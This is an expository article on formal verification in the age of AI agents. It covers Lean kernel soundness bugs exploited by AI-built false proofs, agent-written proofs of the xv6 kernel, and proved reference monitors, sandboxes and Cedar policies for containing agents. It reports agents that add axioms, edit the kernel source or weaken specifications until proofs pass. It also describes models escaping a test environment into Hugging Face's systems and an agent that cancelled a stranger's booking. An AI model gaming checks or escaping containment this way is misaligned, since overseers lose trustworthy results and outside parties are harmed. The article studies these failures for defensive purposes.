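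### Several kernels or a smaller one

De Moura wrote about the Collatz proof that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are good at exploiting soundness bugs. He argues for having several independent kernels, because disagreement between them exposes bugs that none would catch alone. Lean (2026) had already named four in a June presentation: the official one in C++, nanoda, lean4lean and nanobruijn. Anyone can write another and submit it to a public website for comparison.

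After the Collatz case, de Moura maintained that checking proofs with two kernels still worked, because the false proof had needed two separate bugs. But the old version of nanoda used at the time also accepted the proof. He concluded that users need current versions of both kernels.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a 30 July post on his blog Machine Logic, Paulson asks why Lean's kernel has to do so much. He acknowledges that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs and may have more.

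The kernels of Lean and Rocq contain code for inductive types, such as lists, whose values are built from smaller ones, and for running recursive functions on those values. The proof assistant HOL Light constructs these types and functions from simpler notions outside its kernel, which is only about 500 lines long. If the outside code makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the result.

The bugs of 2026 partly support this argument. The Collatz bug was in the code for inductive types, and the false proofs that OpenAI's agent built from the comparison fault also used that code. A smaller kernel would not have prevented the overflowing counter, which was in the runtime, the supporting code that all compiled Lean programs use. Old versions of the arithmetic library that Lean relied on also had bugs that could produce wrong results.

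The smaller design has drawbacks. People have to construct recursive functions from basic principles, and a long calculation becomes a long chain of elementary steps because the kernel evaluates almost nothing itself. Changing Lean now would also be hard, since more than 9,000 projects on GitHub depend on it.

A smaller kernel is easier to rewrite from scratch, which makes it easier to have several kernels, and it is also easier to prove correct. Researchers have already built a verified implementation of HOL Light's kernel. A similar proof for Lean's kernel would address both the Collatz bug and the comparison fault, though it would still depend on the compiler, the runtime and the hardware working correctly.

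### When one AI system searches every checker

A second checker protects well against an honest author's mistakes. Suppose a faulty command produces invalid proofs, and each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in a thousand. If the checkers' bugs are unrelated, about one in a million gets past both.

The calculation is different when an author deliberately searches for bugs. If an AI system needs a week to find a usable bug in each checker, it needs about two weeks for both, plus the time to construct a single proof that exploits them together. A third checker adds another week, not another factor of a thousand. These figures are invented, but the Collatz proof did exploit a bug in each of two checkers. Combining the bugs can be the hardest part, because each checker has to accept the whole proof. It was possible in July because Lean's kernel ignored the part of the proof where the author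 needed to exploit nanoda's bug.

The checkers' bugs may also be related. Lean4lean inherited one through copied code. Nanoda has its own code but implements the same logic, and it accepted the false proof based on misjudged logical statements. Programmers who work on the same difficult rule can make the same mistake. If the same AI model writes several future checkers, they could contain the same errors, even in different programming languages.

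Kumar believes the timing of the two bugs behind the Collatz proof was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix for Lean's kernel, suggests that both bugs came to light in the same month because models had become strong enough to find them. Either way, a published bug report can help an attacker target anyone who hasn't updated yet.

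Even so, the current version of nanoda would have rejected the Collatz proof. Nanoda also rejected the two proofs based on the comparison fault, and the memory fault did not affect it. A receiver running up-to-date versions of both kernels would therefore have accepted a falsehood in one of the four known cases. Four cases are too few to estimate a general rate, but they justify the modest effort of a second check.

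Defenders can use the same models to find bugs in the checker. Hulin, Selsam and Trail of Bits all reported the bugs their AI systems found, and each fix permanently removes one way to exploit the checker. Because Lean stores its proofs, a receiver can recheck every accepted proof after a kernel fix, and any proof that depended on the bug should fail. But by then, the software that relied on that proof may have been in use for months.

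## Proving whole systems with AI agents, and keeping them proved

Most benchmark tasks concern a single function. An operating-system kernel is a harder test because thousands of lines share the same memory, several processor cores run them at once, and the power can fail at any moment. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small Unix-like kernel for teaching. People wrote its 6,657 lines of C and assembly without verification in mind. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote the whole proof in Rocq, except for tool-generated files.

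### What the console may show

The main theorem describes what a person at the console can see. If someone types "echo hello world", the system may print only "hello world" or one of a fixed set of errors, such as running out of memory. The theorem also covers several other commands, pipes between them, and files. If a user writes the word "again" to a file, restarts the machine and searches the file for the letter "a", the search must return "again".

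This short statement implies a great deal about the kernel, because printing even two words requires it to start up, find the right program on disk, give it memory, switch between processes and handle interrupts. A fault in any of these steps that led to wrong output would make the theorem false. If users do damage, for example by overwriting the shell (the program that reads their commands), the theorem guarantees nothing about the output, but the kernel's invariants still hold.

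Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved the theorem about the bytes the processor runs. A proof about C source code carries over to the running program only if the compiler translated the code correctly. The compiler is then part of the trusted computing base, which is everything the proof does not cover but relies on to be correct. CompCert's developers solved this problem by proving a compiler correct. For xv6, a script copied the compiled kernel into Rocq as data, and the proof shows what those bytes do on a formal model of a RISC-V processor. If the compiler had introduced a fault that violated the theorem, the proof would have failed, so nobody has to trust the compiler, assembler or linker.

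The proof therefore has to account for whatever the compiler did. To find a process's position in a table, xv6 divides the distance between two addresses by 360, the size of one entry. The compiler, GCC, replaces this division with a shift, which divides by 8, and a multiplication by M, which takes the place of dividing by 45. M is a constant for which 45 × M leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2⁶⁴. A 64-bit processor drops all multiples of 2⁶⁴, so multiplying an exact multiple of 45 by M gives the same result as dividing it by 45. The same method works with 4-bit numbers, which drop multiples of 16. There, multiplying by 11 divides multiples of 3 by 3. For example, 6 × 11 is 66, and dropping 64 leaves 2. The xv6 proof includes an argument that GCC's version is correct.

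Several cores running at once can interleave their steps in a vast number of orders. The proof handles this with concurrent separation logic, in which every piece of memory has an owner and code may touch only what it owns. In the ledger, a lock could own all the balances together with the invariant. When a core takes the lock, it gains ownership of the balances, and the proof may assume that the invariant holds. The core can break the invariant partway through a transfer, because no other core can reach the balances in the meantime, but it must restore the invariant before releasing the lock. The author can then prove transfer as if nothing else were running.

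### What the agents did and what people did

The project took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or about 240 for each line of the kernel. Tools generated about a fifth of those lines, including the processor model and the copy of the binary. The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. A typical one was "finish the consoleintr proof". Claude ran for 2,153 hours, counting parallel sessions separately. These figures are slightly too low because about 9% of the session records are missing. The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers.

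Nobody had to read most of those lines, because Rocq checks the proofs and the main theorem doesn't mention the contracts of individual functions. The researchers could therefore let agents draft many of those contracts without fully auditing them. If an agent writes a postcondition that is too weak, the proof of some caller fails. If it writes a precondition that nothing can satisfy, no caller can use the function, and the proof of the main theorem can't be completed.

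People do have to judge the main theorem and the definitions it uses, which come to 4,627 lines. About 1,600 of them describe what the console may show, and most of the rest describe memory and devices. The official RISC-V processor model adds 21,000 lines. The part that Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to get right without Rocq's help is tiny compared with the proof, but even without the processor model it is about 70% as long as the kernel.

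Agents could prove a clear specification but were bad at finding useful abstractions, so the researchers' main contribution was to choose these. When agents worked on the file system, their specifications described the raw contents of disk blocks and became too long and fragile to use. The proofs succeeded after the researchers made the specifications describe files and directories instead. Agents also needed help deciding which part of the kernel should own which memory.

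Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich attribute this to their own incomplete understanding of the tasks they had set. They discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal, and three parts of the kernel needed three such rounds. Review by other agents could also help. One agent had revised its disk cache design for about two days without success. Two other agents then criticised the design in about ten rounds over a few hours, after which the original agent finished the proof in about two hours.

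Agents sometimes bypassed a difficult proof instead of completing it. One had to prove that the function for creating a file always receives an unused slot on the disk. In one attempt it changed the kernel's source code until the proof worked, and in another it added an axiom. The researchers noticed the changed source because the agent had no permission to alter the official copy, and they noticed the axiom because it appeared in an automatically generated list. The original claim was false because a different function marked a deleted file's slot as free too early, so two processes could use the same slot.

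Another failure was harder to see. Near the end of the project, the theorem that files survive a power cut was vacuous, because it assumed that the machine always restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded this among many minor details in a design document, but the researchers hadn't read that far. They learned of it only when they asked an agent to confirm that all the work was finished.

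### Bugs and limits

The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in the search program grep. It also exposed a bug in the official RISC-V model, which could restore access to a page of memory just after another core had withdrawn that access.

Ordinary testing was unlikely to find some of these bugs. The kernel's start-up code didn't switch on a processor feature that xv6 needs, but its developers had tested it only on QEMU, which imitates the hardware and switches the feature on by default. In another case, two parts of the kernel wrote to the console without coordinating. Each part had a valid proof, but both proofs assumed ownership of the same output buffer, so the agents could not combine them. One bug violated no invariant. A request to stop process 0, which doesn't exist, caused the kernel to stop some future process as soon as it started. The researchers discovered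 this when they tried to write down what the function that handles such requests was supposed to do.

The theorem has three stated limits:

- It is a safety property, so a system that never prints anything satisfies it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 to confirm that it does respond, but they have not proved that it always will.
- It does not cover non-interference, so one process might still learn another's secrets.
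- It assumes a particular memory model. In this model, a core may see other cores' writes late and may reorder its own reads. The RISC-V standard allows still weaker ordering, and the theorem doesn't apply to processors that make use of that freedom.

The researchers compared their model of the machine with QEMU, a physical circuit board and a simulated chip. Their 77 tests revealed 35 discrepancies. Most were harmless to xv6, but one was serious: the model's disk carried out requests in order, whereas QEMU's may reorder them. They corrected the model and repaired the proofs. Some known differences remain, and tests cannot rule out others.

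### What proofs cost now

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would soon make verification vastly cheaper and so bring it into mainstream software engineering. He expected specialists to guide the process at first but thought it could become fully automatic within a few years. The hard part would then be writing the right specification, and the remaining obstacle to adoption would be culture rather than technology.

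The xv6 project supports his claim about cost. It took at most about seven person-months, assuming both researchers worked full time for all 102 days. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years for a kernel of similar length. The xv6 proof has far more lines per line of code than seL4's or CompCert's, so a proof's length no longer indicates how much human work it took. The xv6 proof is longer partly because it works at the level of machine instructions. The agents also spelled out many steps that a human author would have left to an automatic search, because this made the proof faster to check. An agent later translated the whole proof into Lean with much less supervision, and the new version is about half as long.

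The comparison with seL4 is only rough. Its developers proved that the kernel does everything an abstract specification requires, which is a different guarantee from the console theorem, and they had fewer tools to build on. But their kernel runs on one core and seldom allows interrupts, while xv6 runs on several cores that can be interrupted at almost any time.

A closer comparison is FSCQ, a verified file system that Kaashoek, Zeldovich and others published in 2015. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that it took several researchers about a year and a half. FSCQ handles only one operation at a time, whereas the xv6 file system handles several at once and makes up only about 30% of the kernel. Some proofs by hand took less work. *FM-AGENT* also mentions a cluster-management controller that took about two and a half person-months to write and verify.

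Verifying whole systems is not yet fully automated. Both researchers on the xv6 project have worked on verified systems for more than a decade, and one of them, Kaashoek, co-wrote xv6. Kleppmann guessed that a few hundred people in the world could write proofs like seL4's. The xv6 project shows that two such experts can now achieve far more than before, but not that an ordinary product team could do the same.

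The project is also not evidence that verification has become mainstream. People wrote its code, so it doesn't test whether companies will accept AI-written code on the basis of a proof. Kleppmann himself points out that users, rather than developers, bear much of the cost of bugs. Cheaper proofs help, but a company that loses little when its software fails still has little reason to pay for them.

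### A language model in place of the checker

Ding and colleagues apply similar reasoning to much larger programs, but without a proof. Their system, FM-Agent, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write a plain-language precondition and postcondition for every function. The model then goes through each function block by block and works out what must hold after each block. If the last result doesn't imply the postcondition, the model has found a possible bug, and it writes up to ten tests for the complete program. FM-Agent reports the bug only if one of these tests triggers it.

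FM-Agent bases each function's specification largely on how other functions use it. A specification taken from faulty code tends to repeat the fault. For example, a C compiler written by Claude Code has a function that recognises C keywords. To save time, the function rejects any word that doesn't start with one of 16 characters, including the keyword "nullptr". When the researchers had a model write the specification from this code alone, the model listed the 16 characters as a requirement. The specification based on the function's callers required it to recognise all keywords, which exposed the bug.

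The researchers tested FM-Agent on four systems written by coding agents, each 11,000 to 143,000 lines long. In about two days it found 522 new bugs, although developers had already tested at least three of the systems thoroughly. One of the four, a C compiler, had 339 of the bugs. A simpler version of FM-Agent, which took specifications from the code and asked the model to judge the code directly, found only 57 bugs in the compiler.

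No proof checker confirms FM-Agent's overall reasoning. The model writes the specifications, draws the conclusions and checks whether they follow. When a condition is precise enough, FM-Agent can pass it to an SMT solver as a formula, but this step is optional and the model writes the formula. Ding and colleagues state that their method is not sound and should complement formal verifiers, not replace them.

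The difference matters most when FM-Agent reports no bugs. In a preliminary experiment, Claude correctly predicted the results of small functions in 438 of 444 cases. That is accurate enough to find bugs, since a test then confirms each one. But a single wrong conclusion can hide a bug, and no test confirms the judgment that a function is correct. FM-Agent also handles only sequential code, so it could not do the reasoning about several cores that the xv6 proof required.

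### Changing proved code

A proof applies to one version of a program, and software keeps changing. Contracts limit how much of the proof a change affects. If an agent rewrites the body of transfer but keeps its contract, the verifier only has to recheck transfer, because the proof of the salary function never depended on that body. If the agent changes the contract, the verifier also has to recheck every function that calls transfer. If one of those functions then needs a different contract, the verifier has to recheck its callers too.

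Both situations have occurred in Linux. *OSFOUNDRY* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Linux developers twice replaced the algorithm that shares out processor time, while keeping the interface that the rest of the kernel uses. But when they redesigned the feature that limits the resources a group of programs can use, they also had to change memory allocation, scheduling, storage and networking.

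OSFoundry, a system of AI agents, keeps such dependencies in a written specification that lists what each module assumes about others and what it guarantees to them. To make a change, a developer edits the specification, and the agents pass any new guarantees on to the modules that depend on them and revise the code. From about 8,000 lines of specification, the agents built an operating system that starts up and passes all 70 of its tests. They later added a graphical interface in the same way.

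On 11 repair tasks in the Linux kernel, OSFoundry was 1.8 times as accurate as OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-5.5. But Zhang and colleagues say that it provides no machine-checked proofs. It relies on tests and on reviews by another agent, so an error can remain if the agents overlook a dependency and no test covers it. A verifier would reject the dependent module if its proof needed a guarantee that no longer existed.

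Proofs about compiled code take more work to maintain when the source changes. One new line in the C source of xv6 can move addresses throughout the binary and break the proofs of functions that nobody edited. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved their proof to a new version of the kernel 26 times. Half of these updates changed more than 2,800 lines of specification and proof. The median update took an agent 35 minutes and needed two prompts. All the measured updates together used only 1.8% of the agents' time. The slowest update took 12.2 hours, because a new check in the C code had changed a specification as well as the addresses. The researchers doubt that human proof engineers would have been willing to repair the proofs after every recompilation.

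The hardware model can change too. After the researchers fixed the bug in the official RISC-V model, adapting the proof to the corrected version took almost 11 hours of agent time.

Proofs that rely on an SMT solver can fail even when the program hasn't changed, and engineers call such proofs brittle. The solver uses rules of thumb to order its search and stops after a time limit. A new version of the solver, or a small edit nearby, may change that order and cause the solver to run out of time.

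Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, reports a case from AdaCore, where he is chief product officer. Seven years earlier he had proved SPARK code that moves data between areas of memory. The code had not changed, but the latest prover could no longer prove it. He expected the repair to take several days and had put it off for years. He gave an AI agent the code, the tools and his old blog post about the proof, and with a few hints it repaired the proof in about an hour. He then had it rework the proof so that the solver had less to do, which cut the time limit from 600 seconds to 120.

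This is a single example from a company that sells SPARK tools, and the file already contained much of the reasoning behind the proof. The task also suited an agent unusually well because the specification was fixed, the code was known to be correct, and the prover showed which checks still failed after every edit.

### A fee on each transfer

New features are harder, because they can conflict with the specification. Suppose the bank asks an agent to charge the payer a fee of 1 for each transfer, and the agent changes the code like this:

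```
  bal[a] := bal[a] - amount - 1
  bal[b] := bal[b] + amount
```

With 100 in one account and 50 in the other, a transfer of 30 now leaves 69 and 80. The total falls from 150 to 149, so the verifier can no longer prove that it stays the same. The proof that balances never become negative fails too, because a payer who sends the whole 100 would end up with −1.

Some changes to the contract follow directly from the bank's request. The precondition must become amount + 1 <= bal[a], and the payer's postcondition must include the fee. The salary function, for example, then needs a new proof that the employer can afford the fees as well as the salaries.

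The invariant about the total does not have to change, because charging a fee doesn't require money to disappear. The agent can credit the fee to an account f that belongs to the bank:

```
  bal[f] := bal[f] + 1
```

The changes of −31, +30 and +1 add up to zero, so the verifier can again prove that the total stays the same. The postcondition that all other accounts stay unchanged now needs an exception for f.

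The agent could also leave out the fee account and rewrite the rule about the total:

```
  ensures total(bal) <= old(total(bal))
```

The corresponding invariant is that the balances add up to at most T. This also produces a valid proof, with less work, but it would also allow a maintenance function that sets every balance to zero. Functions that leave the total unchanged satisfy both the old and new invariants, so their proofs still succeed and don't reveal that a protection was lost.

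An agent that is allowed to edit both the code and the specification can make them agree by weakening the specification, and the proof then no longer restricts the code as people intended. Changes to the invariant therefore need separate approval. In the fee example, approving a charge of 1 to the payer did not include approving a change that lets money disappear from the ledger.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich had this problem early on, when they kept each function's specification and proof in the same file. Agents often changed the specification to make the proof easier, sometimes until it was vacuous. The researchers then put specifications and proofs in separate files, which made it clear to the agents what they were allowed to change. A bank could go further and block the agent from editing the invariant by keeping a trusted copy, as comparator does. Changes to code and proofs could then go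 through automatically once the verifier accepts them, while a change to the invariant would wait for a person to review it. The reviewer should see a numerical example of the change's effect, such as a total of 150 that stays at 150 under the old rule but can fall to anything from 149 to 0 under the new one.

Sometimes the invariant should change. If the bank passes the fees on to an outside company, the money leaves the ledger. A better invariant would be that the balances plus all fees paid out add up to T, which still rules out a function that wipes the accounts. An agent can propose that version and prove it, but only the bank knows where the fees are supposed to go.

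## Proving the layer around the code instead of the code

A bank's AI agents may rewrite its web form, monthly reports and payroll program every week. Proving each new version correct would take a lot of work, and most of this code couldn't harm the ledger if it could change balances only through another program. The bank can therefore prove one small component that alone holds the balances and carries out transfers, and run any other code without proving it.

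Calls from unproved code come with no proof of the precondition, unlike the dangerous calls in Kamran and colleagues' scheme, so the component must check the condition at runtime. For the ledger, "requires 0 <= amount <= bal[a]" becomes an if-statement that refuses the transfer when the condition is false. The function then has a weaker precondition and must preserve the invariant for any amount a caller sends.

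Security engineers call this component a reference monitor, a term that goes back to a 1972 study for the US Air Force. *Causality Laundering* (2026), which describes a monitor for the tool calls of AI agents, lists three classical conditions:

1. The monitor checks every relevant action, and no other route leads to the protected resource.
2. The code behind the monitor cannot change the monitor or its rules.
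3. The monitor is simple enough for people to analyse completely.

The third condition makes a proof practical, but a proof about the monitor's decisions does not establish the other two. If a maintenance script can write directly to the file that stores the balances, the balances are unprotected even though every theorem about the monitor is still true. A layer beneath the monitor has to block the script's access to that file, so engineers have also proved the isolation that an operating system or a sandbox provides.

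A monitor that can only allow or refuse actions enforces safety properties, so it can stop a bad transfer but cannot make the payroll program request a good one.

### Isolation in seL4

The kernel seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it contains only the most basic functions and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. Besides the proof that its C code meets the specification, its developers have a further proof for some configurations that covers the compiled binary. They also proved three security properties of the specification, which carry over to the code:

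- Integrity: a program cannot modify data without authorisation.
- Availability: a program cannot interfere with other programs' access to resources.
- Confidentiality: a program cannot learn information from other programs without authorisation.

These theorems assume nothing about how the programs work, so they also hold for code an agent has just written. Similarly, xv6's kernel invariants hold whatever programs its users run.

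seL4's integrity guarantee assumes that isolated components have no write access to each other. If a developer lets the web form write to the ledger's memory, the kernel will correctly allow the web form to change the balances. The seL4 developers created capDL, a language for listing which component may access what. In some configurations, a verified program sets up the system to match that list when the machine starts, but the developer still has to write the list correctly.

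seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the rest of the trusted computing base. It includes the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. Devices that write directly to memory must not misbehave. The confidentiality proof covers information stored in the kernel, but not what a program could infer from how long operations take.

The developers report no functional defect in verified code since they completed the correctness proof in 2009. Over the same period, they found defects in unverified configurations and small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code. These results are self-reported, but the contrast is informative because the verified and unverified code belong to the same project.

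### Sandboxes for compiled code

A kernel separates programs with the processor's memory protection. A software sandbox can separate them inside a single process by adding checks to the code. The best-known example is WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that browsers and cloud services run. Each program gets one block of memory. If the block holds n bytes, a program may access w bytes at position i only if

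i + w ≤ n

A block of 65,536 bytes has positions 0 to 65,535. If a program tries to read 8 bytes starting at position 65,530, the sum of the position and the length is 65,538, which is larger than the block, so the program stops. A proof also has to show that this addition cannot overflow to a small result.

The main theorem about such a sandbox is that a program that starts in an acceptable state is still in one after any number of machine steps. A state is acceptable if the program has accessed only its own memory and called only the outside functions it is allowed to call. This invariant holds for every program the sandbox runs, including malicious ones.

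One way to obtain this theorem is to prove that the compiler inserts the checks correctly. Another is to verify that the checks are present in the compiled machine code. This second approach resembles proof-carrying code, and *WaVe*, by Johnson, Laufer and colleagues, points out that it removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. The paper's own system is a verified runtime, which handles a sandboxed program's requests to the operating system.

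The sandbox protects what lies outside it. *MSWasm* (2022) notes that a C program's memory errors survive compilation to WebAssembly, so the program can still corrupt its own data. If the bank put the ledger and the web form in the same sandbox, a fault in the web form could overwrite the balances without violating the theorem. The boundary therefore has to separate the unproved code from the data that code must not damage. *MSWasm* also proposes an extension to WebAssembly that stops a program at its first memory error.

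### Cedar's rules for allowing a request

Memory boundaries cannot express a rule such as "clerks may refund up to 500". Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed the language Cedar for rules of this kind. A Cedar policy either permits or forbids certain requests, and a component called the authorizer combines the policies like this:

allow ⇔ at least one permit policy applies, and no forbid policy applies

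Suppose one policy permits clerks to refund up to 500 and another forbids refunds on frozen accounts. Cedar allows a clerk to refund 200 on an ordinary account. It denies the same refund on a frozen account because the second policy forbids it, and it denies a refund of 600 because no policy permits it.

In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe seven properties they proved in Lean. Three follow closely from the rule above: Cedar denies a request if no permit policy applies, denies it if any forbid policy applies, and allows it only if some permit policy applies. They also proved that the order of the policies makes no difference and that Cedar's functions always terminate.

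The other two properties concern parts of Cedar where a mistake would be harder to see. To save time, Cedar evaluates only a subset of the policies, which it selects by the person and the resource they name. *Cedar* (2024) states the required property as follows, where C is the full set of policies:

for every policy c in C: c is not in the selected subset ⇒ c cannot apply to the request

Without this guarantee, the selection could omit a forbid policy that should have blocked the request.

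Cedar's validator checks policies before use. The last property is that evaluating a policy the validator has accepted never causes a type error. This matters for security because Cedar ignores a policy whose evaluation fails, so a forbid policy with a misspelled attribute might forbid nothing. The validator accounts for 4,686 of the 5,714 lines of proof.

All seven theorems are about a 1,673-line model of Cedar written in Lean. The production version has 15,693 lines of Rust, and nobody has proved that it behaves like the model. Disselkoen and colleagues instead generate millions of random policies and requests, run both versions and compare the results. Writing the model and proofs exposed four bugs, and testing exposed 21 more. Comparing the Rust code with the model exposed ten of those 21, so some errors came from differences between the proved design and the running program. The team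 considered verifying the Rust code directly but judged in 2024 that the available tools were not ready.

In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) narrow this gap for a monitor of agents' tool calls. Their system compiles the Lean functions and runs them as the monitor, so the theorems are about the functions that make the decisions. They still have to trust the Lean compiler and runtime, and the Python code that translates the policies and passes on the calls.

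Companies can already use Cedar to control agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the general release of a service for this on 3 March. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against Cedar policies before letting it through. The customer still has to make sure every consequential tool is behind the gateway.

### A proof about an agent framework

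*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, verifies a layer of this kind inside PocketFlow, a minimalist agent framework that represents a workflow as a graph of steps. An agent framework is the software that carries out the actions requested in a model's output.

The Dafny proof represents the language model as a procedure without a body. The verifier can assume only that the procedure returns a value of the type Action, which has four variants here, so the proof has to cover all four. It therefore holds whether a careful model, a hostile one or a random number generator chooses the actions.

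The policy allows the framework to read files only under one workspace directory, call only tools on an approved list, and continue only up to a maximum number of steps. Moon and Varshney write a policy as a condition on a single step:

Π(s, a, e, s′)

Here s is the state before the step, a is the action the model requested, e is the event the framework emitted, and s′ is the state afterwards. If the framework rejects an action, e is an event with no outside effect.

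The theorem relates a simple abstract machine M to a concrete machine I, which describes how the framework operates. It has two premises:

1. M satisfies its policy Π_M at every step, for every possible sequence of actions.
2. I refines M. Their initial states match, and for every step of I, M has a matching step with the same action. Whenever the step of M satisfies Π_M, the matching step of I satisfies the concrete policy Π_I.

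Together, the two premises imply that every step of I satisfies Π_I, whatever actions the model chooses. To prove this, Moon and Varshney take any run of I and build a matching run of M, one step at a time, with the same actions. Every step of M's run obeys Π_M by the first premise, so every step of I's run satisfies Π_I by the second. Most of the work is proving the two premises for a particular framework, and Dafny checks those proofs.

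To apply the theorem to a deployed agent, Moon and Varshney need another assumption, which they call effect exclusivity: every outside effect available to the agent passes through the typed interface and corresponds to an event in the model. This is the first reference-monitor condition again, and the Dafny proof does not establish it. The remaining trusted base consists of:

- the concrete policy and the definitions that match the states and events of the two machines;
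- Dafny's verifier and its compiler, which translates the proved code into Python;
- the code that turns the language model's raw output into an Action.

The list does not include the language model, its training or its prompts. Moon and Varshney recommend an ordinary sandbox underneath the framework to guard against faults that the proof does not cover.

How much the proof guarantees depends on the interface. An action such as "read this file" has a path that the policy can test. If the interface also offered "run this shell command", the policy could control little of what the command does. Moon and Varshney also exclude properties that depend on the meaning of the model's text, such as truthfulness.

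Language models wrote both the specification and the proof, so the specification might merely redescribe the code, which would then satisfy it automatically. Moon and Varshney guard against this with an information barrier. The model that writes the safety property is given the interface and a template, but not the implementation, and later steps cannot change the property. The barrier controls only the model's input, so the model could still draw on PocketFlow's public code from its training.

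Each specification must also pass three gates before the final verification:

1. Dafny can parse and type-check the file within 30 seconds.
2. If a script removes almost all of the proof's invariant and empties its lemmas, verification fails.
3. If a language model introduces a plausible error into the proof file, verification fails.

Moon and Varshney tried this on two small workflows, in four runs with and without the barrier. Every specification passed the gates and the final verification, but part of one was vacuous. The workflow it covered recorded which documents it had read, and the template had no field for this. Without the barrier, the model left the template's list of tool calls empty, so the condition "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was true because there were no calls to check. With the barrier, the model used the list to represent the documents, and the condition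 restricted them as intended. The gates did not catch the vacuous version because they alter the proof, not the policy. Moon and Varshney suggest also checking that each such list can contain something.

### Writes under one directory

PocketFlow's read policy requires every recorded path to start with the workspace directory. Such a path can still lead to a file outside that directory, depending on how the layer handles special names such as "..", which means "go up one level". A smaller layer makes the proof easier to follow.

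Suppose an agent may write files only under /srv/agent. The layer stores a path as a list of names, so root is [srv, agent], and it records every path it writes to:

```
handle(action)
  if action is Write(path, data)
    p := normalize(root + path)
    if inside(p)
      disk_write(p, data)
      written := written + [p]
```

The condition inside(p) means that p begins with the names in root and has at least one more name. The function normalize goes through the names from left to right. It skips ".", removes the last name it kept at each "..", and keeps every other name.

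| Requested path | Path after normalization | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| drafts/plan.txt | /srv/agent/drafts/plan.txt | write |
| drafts/../plan.txt | /srv/agent/plan.txt | write |
| ../bank/ledger | /srv/bank/ledger | refuse |
| ../agent-old/plan.txt | /srv/agent-old/plan.txt | refuse |

The last row shows why the layer compares whole names. As plain text, "/srv/agent-old" also begins with "/srv/agent".

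A first version of the invariant is that inside(p) holds for every p in written. The proof has four cases:

1. At the start, written is empty, so the invariant holds.
2. If the layer accepts a write, the if-statement has just confirmed inside(p) for the new entry, and the old entries have not changed.
3. If the layer refuses a write, written stays the same.
4. If the action is not a write, written also stays the same.

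The proof succeeds, but the invariant is too weak. The proof never uses normalize, so it would also succeed if normalize returned its input unchanged. The path for the third request would then be [srv, agent, .., bank, ledger], which satisfies inside because it begins with the names in root, even though it leads to the bank's directory.

It needs a second clause: no path in written contains "." or "..". Case 2 now requires a lemma that normalize returns only ordinary names. The lemma follows from the loop invariant that all names kept so far are ordinary. The invariant holds for the empty list at the start, and it still holds after the loop skips a name, removes one or adds an ordinary one.

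The Rust library strict-path includes a machine-checked proof of a similar property, using stand-ins for real path components. The tool, Kani, checks every sequence of eight components, whereas the loop invariant covers paths of any length. The library's function also differs in that it ignores a ".." that would lead above the root, rather than refusing the path, so the path stays inside.

Even with both clauses, the proof covers only path names. It protects the files only if the operating system opens the file that the normalized path appears to name. A symbolic link, which is a name that redirects to another location, can prevent this. The author must either assume that the directory contains no such links or leave path resolution to a component that does it safely. WASI, the standard interface between WebAssembly programs and the operating system, requires a directory handle and a relative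 path for every file operation. Linux has a corresponding option that confines the search for a file to the given directory.

### Faulty mechanisms and permissive policies

An agent can reach something it should have been kept away from because the layer failed to enforce its rules, or because the rules allowed the access. Both happened in 2026. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition for AI security, describes how OpenAI's models left a sealed test environment through previously unknown software flaws and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In that case, enforcement failed. In another case, an agent that was supposed to book a gym class cancelled a stranger's reservation. It had legitimately been given permission to cancel reservations, but the rules didn't limit whose reservations it could cancel.

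CoSAI calls these failures of containment and of authority. Its containment category includes faulty mechanisms, but also cases where agents used network access that people had left open by mistake. This can happen even if a firewall works correctly, because its settings may be wrong.

If its assumptions hold, a proof of the mechanism rules out faults that would let the layer allow something its rules forbid. It does not rule out an overly permissive policy or a wrong setting, which the layer would enforce as written.

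People can analyse the policy separately. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes tools that turn Cedar policies into formulas for an SMT solver. One tool checks whether the policies deny every possible request and, if they don't, produces a request that they allow. Torlak proved in Lean that five such analyses give correct answers if the solver does. A demonstration tool built on them found possible mistakes in the policies of three of eight example applications.

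Other analyses compare two versions of a policy. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop that allows bulk discounts except on limited editions. An administrator adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, although the longer rule looks stricter. The analysis shows that the new policy is more permissive.

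Rules that depend on earlier actions need a proof over whole sequences of actions. *Tether* (2026) describes a system in which a language model tries to prove in Lean, by induction, that a policy preserves the user's chosen invariants over sequences of any length. One invariant is that secret data never reaches the agent's context, the text the agent's model works from.

All these methods need somebody to state what the policy should guarantee. Shivakumar and colleagues use the example of an agent that is allowed to send the public part of a report to Alice once. A policy that checks only the recipient, the number of messages and whether the text is public would also let the agent send Alice unrelated public text. A monitor can prevent this only if somebody also writes a rule about where the text came from.

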